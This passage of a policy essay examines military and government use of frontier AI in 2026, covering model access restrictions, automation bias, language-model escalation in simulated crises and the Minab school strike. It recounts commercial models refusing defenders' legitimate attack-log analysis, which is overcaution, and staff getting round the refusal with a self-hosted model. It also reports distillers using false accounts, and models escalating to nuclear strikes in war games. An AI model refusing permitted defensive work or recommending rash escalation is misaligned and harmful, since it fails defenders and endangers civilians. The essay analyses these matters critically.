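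Governments in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand lost access without warning, as did Britain's AI Security Institute. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that they kept the older Mythos Preview, and quotes two sceptics. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that a ban on foreign nationals would effectively stop an affected company from doing AI research. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, noted that hackers already buy American identities to get into restricted models. Kaiser's objection seems decisive against an export control that relies on customers to prove who they are, since the distillers opened 24,000 false accounts. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic now sells a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public.

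### "Almost all of our classified systems"

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

He was speaking at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. The official page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists the date and the four witnesses but has no transcript, so his words come from press reports. The claim is also second-hand, since Rudd doesn't seem to have repeated it in public.

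An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had found certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

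Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that taking the statement literally would be a mistake. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out that caveat. By then, people on social media were presenting the quotation as news that the NSA had confirmed a breach (Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*).

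Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the testers almost certainly gave the model a starting point inside. Nobody has said how much access they gave it, how many systems "almost all" refers to, or whether anyone was defending them. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to choose strong words. He argued for it again in a Senate speech on 21 July, warning that models could be "stolen and repurposed by hostile actors". *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), the text his office published, doesn't mention Mythos.

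Both accounts support the more modest claim that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some very well-protected systems. That is a good reason to repair the flaws, but it doesn't show whether a foreign hacker with the same model could get in from outside.

### Limiting misuse and staying ahead

A lab that withholds a model mainly wants to stop anyone from doing great harm with it. The White House wants that too, but in NSPM-11 it also calls for "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. It told agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff.

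A lab wants to keep its safeguards attached to the model and the government wants to keep the model out of Chinese hands, but both aims require the same security for the weights and the same vetting of staff. Labs and the government also agree on releasing the most capable models in stages, though they may disagree about who should get access first. Anthropic began with organisations that maintain or depend on important software. Under the June order, the government can have a covered model for a month before the other partners get it.

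An intelligence agency could use that month to find flaws in foreign networks. Many of those flaws will also exist in American hospitals, because they run the same software. The US government has a process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. In the June order, the President also created a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, with the NSA among its organisers, but he didn't explain how this process would apply to the flaws it finds. A lab that wants to limit harm, whoever causes it, would prefer every flaw to be repaired.

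Published weights are a harder problem for both defence communities and AI labs. RAND leaves them out of its security levels because guarding one copy is pointless once anyone can download another. A government that wants to deny rivals a capability should therefore oppose publishing the strongest models. But the White House also tells agencies to adapt open-source AI, and a military headquarters may value a model that no vendor can withdraw. The best compromise may be to publish older models and hold back those that are much better at attacking networks, although this works only while competitors hold back too.

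Restricting a model may not keep its abilities from others for long. By July, China's Kimi K3 had completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview, though less often. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, notes that experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to have similar abilities soon. In a letter asking the government to lift the June ban, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists described Mythos as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". A restriction can therefore give defenders some months, which are useful only if they get the model and repair their systems in that time.

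Defenders can't always use commercial models for their work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security staff wanted to use an AI model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that the staff then used GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours instead of days. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.AI, one of the companies that the American agencies accused of distillation seven weeks later.

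Ondrejka wants verified defenders to have access to models that will answer them. He is a senior executive at a company that sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges its commercial interest. He also concedes that an intruder could steal a verified defender's login and that an insider could misuse a model without safeguards. His case is still strong, because refusing the defenders at Hugging Face didn't prevent any harm. The labs' programmes for trusted users are one answer, but a company that applies only after a break-in will probably get access too late.

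The two sides also differ on how much to reveal. Labs publish their models' results on hacking tests, partly to warn people and partly to sell the models. The June order classifies the government's tests and provides for developers to receive results "as appropriate". Secrecy keeps enemies from learning which systems are weak, but it also keeps hospitals from learning how urgently they need to update their software. International Business Times reported in June that the government body that vets models had recently been told to stop publishing its reports. If that body was CAISI, the instruction wasn't absolute, because CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July.

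The Fudan University analysis offers a Chinese academic view of these policies, not a government or army position. It predicts that access to frontier models will depend increasingly on a customer's security record and relations with Washington, and less on ability to pay. Partners in the inner circle would have to accept American standards, and everyone else would find it harder to get models and computing power. The analysis also describes a conflict between the Commerce Department, which worries about leaks, and the NSA, which kept using Mythos Preview for its value in cyber operations.

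Some of America's allies drew a similar lesson. After the June shutdown, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said every nation would be asking "what they need to achieve sovereignty". If a British headquarters had run its port survey summariser on Fable 5, it would have lost the tool overnight. The shutdown came one week after the White House told its own agencies never to depend on a model that a company could switch off.

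## What about failures that have no attacker?

Suppose that nobody tampers with a port survey, the summariser refuses nothing and the weights are safe. The survey dates from 2019, when the main pier was sound, but a storm has since weakened the pier. The summariser accurately repeats what the surveyors wrote, the planners trust it, and a lorry goes through the deck. An incident team would find no intruder, hidden text or misbehaving agent. The planners relied on the summary to judge the pier's current condition, which a 2019 survey couldn't show.

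### How people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for other evidence. It leads people to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow bad advice even when they can see evidence against it.

It can cancel out improvements in the machine. Suppose a model leaves out a share *m* of the warnings in its surveys, the planners compare a share *k* of the summaries with the originals, and each comparison catches a missing warning with probability *c*. The share of warnings that nobody sees is then

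*m*(1 − *kc*)

As an invented example, suppose an early model omits 5% of warnings, and wary planners check every summary and catch 90% of the omissions. They miss 0.5% of all warnings. If its successor omits only 1%, but the planners have come to trust it and check one summary in five, with the same catch rate in those they check, they miss 0.82%. The headquarters misses more warnings even though the model omits a fifth as many. Checking the original wouldn't have saved the lorry, since the original was out of date too.

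Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an experiment with 25 airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. In a simulator, the pilots missed about 55% of the automation's errors, although their other instruments showed the errors. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, even though the other indicators were normal. Some later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. The experiment was small, the pilots were civilians and the equipment is long out of date. But the pilots were professionals doing their own job, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the errors.

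Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn published a much larger test in 2024. They asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew least tended to distrust it slightly. Soldiers might behave differently, but if they don't, a portal that introduces millions of people to language models will move many of them from distrust to the level of knowledge at which over-reliance is most common.

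Telling staff to trust machines less would not reliably prevent these failures. Two military crews shot down the wrong aircraft even though a human was in charge of the decision to fire in each case. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Less trust in the machine might have saved them. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, while the ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded it climbing, so more trust in the machine might have saved the airliner.

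### Language models in simulated crises

A model that recommends what to do next could mislead planners about a war, which is more serious than a summary misleading them about a pier. Researchers have studied what such models recommend by having them play countries in a simulated crisis.

The best-known early study is by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, from January 2024. Each day for two weeks, eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model, chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The worst results came from a raw version of GPT-4, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Nobody sells a raw model like that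 to a military headquarters, and all five models are now outdated.

The study's results are hard to apply for two reasons. The weights, which make one nuclear strike equal to thirty peace gestures, are a judgement. Copies of one model were also reacting to each other, so a slight tendency to retaliate could grow with each exchange.

There was also no human comparison until Lamparth and colleagues supplied one later that year. They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis in teams, then simulated the same teams with language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. This comparison is more useful than a count of nuclear strikes, because war games are designed to produce hard choices and people escalate in them too.

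Elbaum and Panter went further in 2025 and argued that calls to keep language models out of such work were premature. They adapted an earlier escalation experiment, making two simple changes that needed no technical skill, and substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. If an ordinary user can make a model more cautious that easily, the original results are weaker evidence of a fixed character than the headlines suggested. This should also worry commanders, because whoever writes the system prompt can make the model more aggressive, perhaps without meaning to.

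Newer models have also escalated in simulated crises. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply as a deadline approached. Because different models played each other, Payne's result doesn't depend on copies of the same model provoking each other. But the models had been told to lead a country through a nuclear crisis, and they may well have treated it as a game.

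These results already influence discussion of procurement. In a report on the Senate's insider threat bill, Vincent writes that research suggests models acting as military decision-makers lean towards rapid escalation under time pressure. This is a fair summary of some of the studies, but the models in these games made decisions with no superior who could overrule them, whereas a model advising a military staff would not be the decision-maker.

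The simulations can show that a model's advice changes with the prompt, the deadline and the opponent, which is a good reason to vary all three when testing it before a crisis. But they can't measure how often a commander would follow bad advice. That would require giving officers a crisis, a deadline and a model with a known bias, and comparing their choices with those of officers who had no model. Because a real crisis happens only once, an average across games would also be a poor guide to it.

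### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers. Archived copies of the school's website show that it stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound.

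The evidence that American forces carried out the strike is strong, though the US government has not accepted responsibility. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial internal investigation found in March that American forces were probably responsible. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who directs the war as head of US Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made" but also that he didn't think the US was responsible. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US carried out the strike, and concluded that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission asked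 to meet American officials but got no reply.

The cause is much less certain. Stewart and Ali cite people familiar with the matter who said that the officials preparing target packages appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. O'Connor cites press reports that also mention ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The first two explanations don't require AI. In 1999, with no AI involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had misidentified the building and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

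To show that over-reliance on AI contributed, investigators would need to know what the officers saw on their screens, whether that included the age of the record, and whether the officers would have checked further without the software. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but delayed its intelligence review. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

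AI was part of the wider campaign. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform that gathers intelligence and helps officers choose targets, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, although planners prepare many targets long before a war, so the work was less rushed than this rate suggests. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, so an error rate of just one in a thousand would have meant 13 mistaken targets.

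Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, although President Trump had told agencies to stop using the company's products the day before. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). It is plausible that he didn't know, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks the models it has delivered, so his statement doesn't rule out that Claude was at fault.

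In November Iran's ambassador to the UN named both Maven and Claude as tools of the American campaign. He represents one side in the war, and *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that nobody has independently verified his specific allegations. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration said in court that it had used Grok for strikes on Iran. Neither statement connects a model to the school, and the role of any language model in the Minab strike is unknown.

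Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies the existing process can speed up that error, he said, and the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. His argument holds whatever investigators find about Maven. Software that supplies an old record to a fast-moving staff can turn what would have been one person's mistake into part of every plan for that area.

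Better software could also reduce such harm, for example by flagging a school near a target, but there is little sign so far that it has. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reports that harm rose. The rise is weak evidence against the software, because the US relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began. Early Maven also analysed drone video and contained no language model.

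A targeting system can succeed by its own metrics while the war goes badly. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the fighting continued.

### Whose paperwork covers it

An authorising official trying to prevent the accident on the pier would find little about it in the security guidance. The Department of Defense says its tailoring guide "does not establish AI system performance expectations". It refers readers to the Chief Digital and AI Office's Responsible AI Toolkit and to each component's own use cases, and leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

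This makes some sense, because a cybersecurity specialist knows how to stop an intruder but not how often a planner can tolerate a wrong load limit. But the toolkit, first published in 2023, mostly helps teams assess their own projects, and the official who must sign the authorisation can treat the answers as someone else's concern. The policy around the toolkit has also changed, as the January 2026 memorandum that ordered "any lawful use" terms gave "Responsible AI" a new emphasis on models free of ideological tuning. That emphasis doesn't address human errors, such as a tired officer failing to check a date.

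The White House has removed some rules without replacing them. The memorandum that NSPM-11 rescinded came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of high-impact ones and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the new memorandum for having no such framework. EPIC is a privacy group concerned mainly with Americans' rights, but minimum practices for high-impact uses would have covered targeting mistakes too. NSPM-11 does require systems to be reliable, which it defines as performing as required under given conditions, but a summariser that accurately repeats an old survey meets that definition.

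The labs start with the model's output. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests of whether the model makes false statements, but not of how many a person with a deadline would accept. A lab can measure whether a summary matches its source, but to measure what planners then do with the summary, it would need the planners, their workload and their folder.

The Pentagon's medical exercise came closest, because clinicians judged the answers. But they had been asked to find errors, and a doctor doing that is far more alert than one at the end of a night shift.

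### The lab, the contractor and the command

A contractor, such as Palantir, usually works between the lab and the commander, building the system around the model. Each of the three controls something that could have kept the lorry off the pier.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The lab that trains the model | How often the model errs, and whether it points out that a source is old | The files and decisions on a classified network |
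| The contractor that builds the system | Which files reach the model, and whether the screen shows their dates | How carefully staff check the output |
| The command that uses it | The pace of work, who checks what, and the final decision | How the model was trained and where it tends to fail |

Whoever maintains the records is a fourth party, and was the most directly at fault in the case of the 2019 survey. The other three can each truthfully shift the blame to someone else. The lab can say that the summary was accurate, the contractor can say that the date was available on another screen, and the command can say that it had bought an approved product.

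The Senate's insider threat bill would give the Pentagon a better view of its suppliers, but not of failures that have no attacker. If a model accurately summarised an outdated survey and a military unit believed the summary, the model's maker would have nothing to report, and the duty to report wouldn't cover the unit.

Courts are unlikely to settle this either. Relatives of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case against all the defendants in 1992, because American law largely bars such claims over combat. Families in Minab would face the same obstacle.

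The armed forces don't divide responsibility between people and software. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, its personnel remain responsible for how they use the technology, and a trained commander answers for a strike whatever software recommended it. This is better than letting an officer blame the computer. It also fits how armies treat other advice, since a commander who acts on a bad map is still responsible for the result.

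But it is a claim about who answers for a mistake, and it prevents mistakes only if people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for them. Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots in their study that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. The pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did double-check more and made fewer errors. In a later experiment with students, making people answer for their accuracy did reduce errors. Accountability can therefore work if it is specific and people feel it themselves, but a sentence in a policy doesn't guarantee that.

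In practice, accountability is inconsistent. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon published a redacted investigation within seven months. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people and charged nobody with a crime. Nine months after Minab, no published investigation shows other commands what to check.

Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If a command uses the time saved to process more targets, its officers have no more time to question each recommendation than before, and perhaps less. The command could instead use some of that time to recheck targets near schools.

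A headquarters can measure whether its planners are checking summaries. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fictitious images of weapons into the pictures they see and recording how many they catch. The planners' supervisor could similarly remove a load limit from one summary in fifty, or insert a survey that a newer one contradicts, and correct the planners before anyone acts on it. The authorising official would have a reason to trust the arrangement if the planners caught 19 out of 20 errors, but nobody could claim that a trained human was a safeguard if they caught only four.
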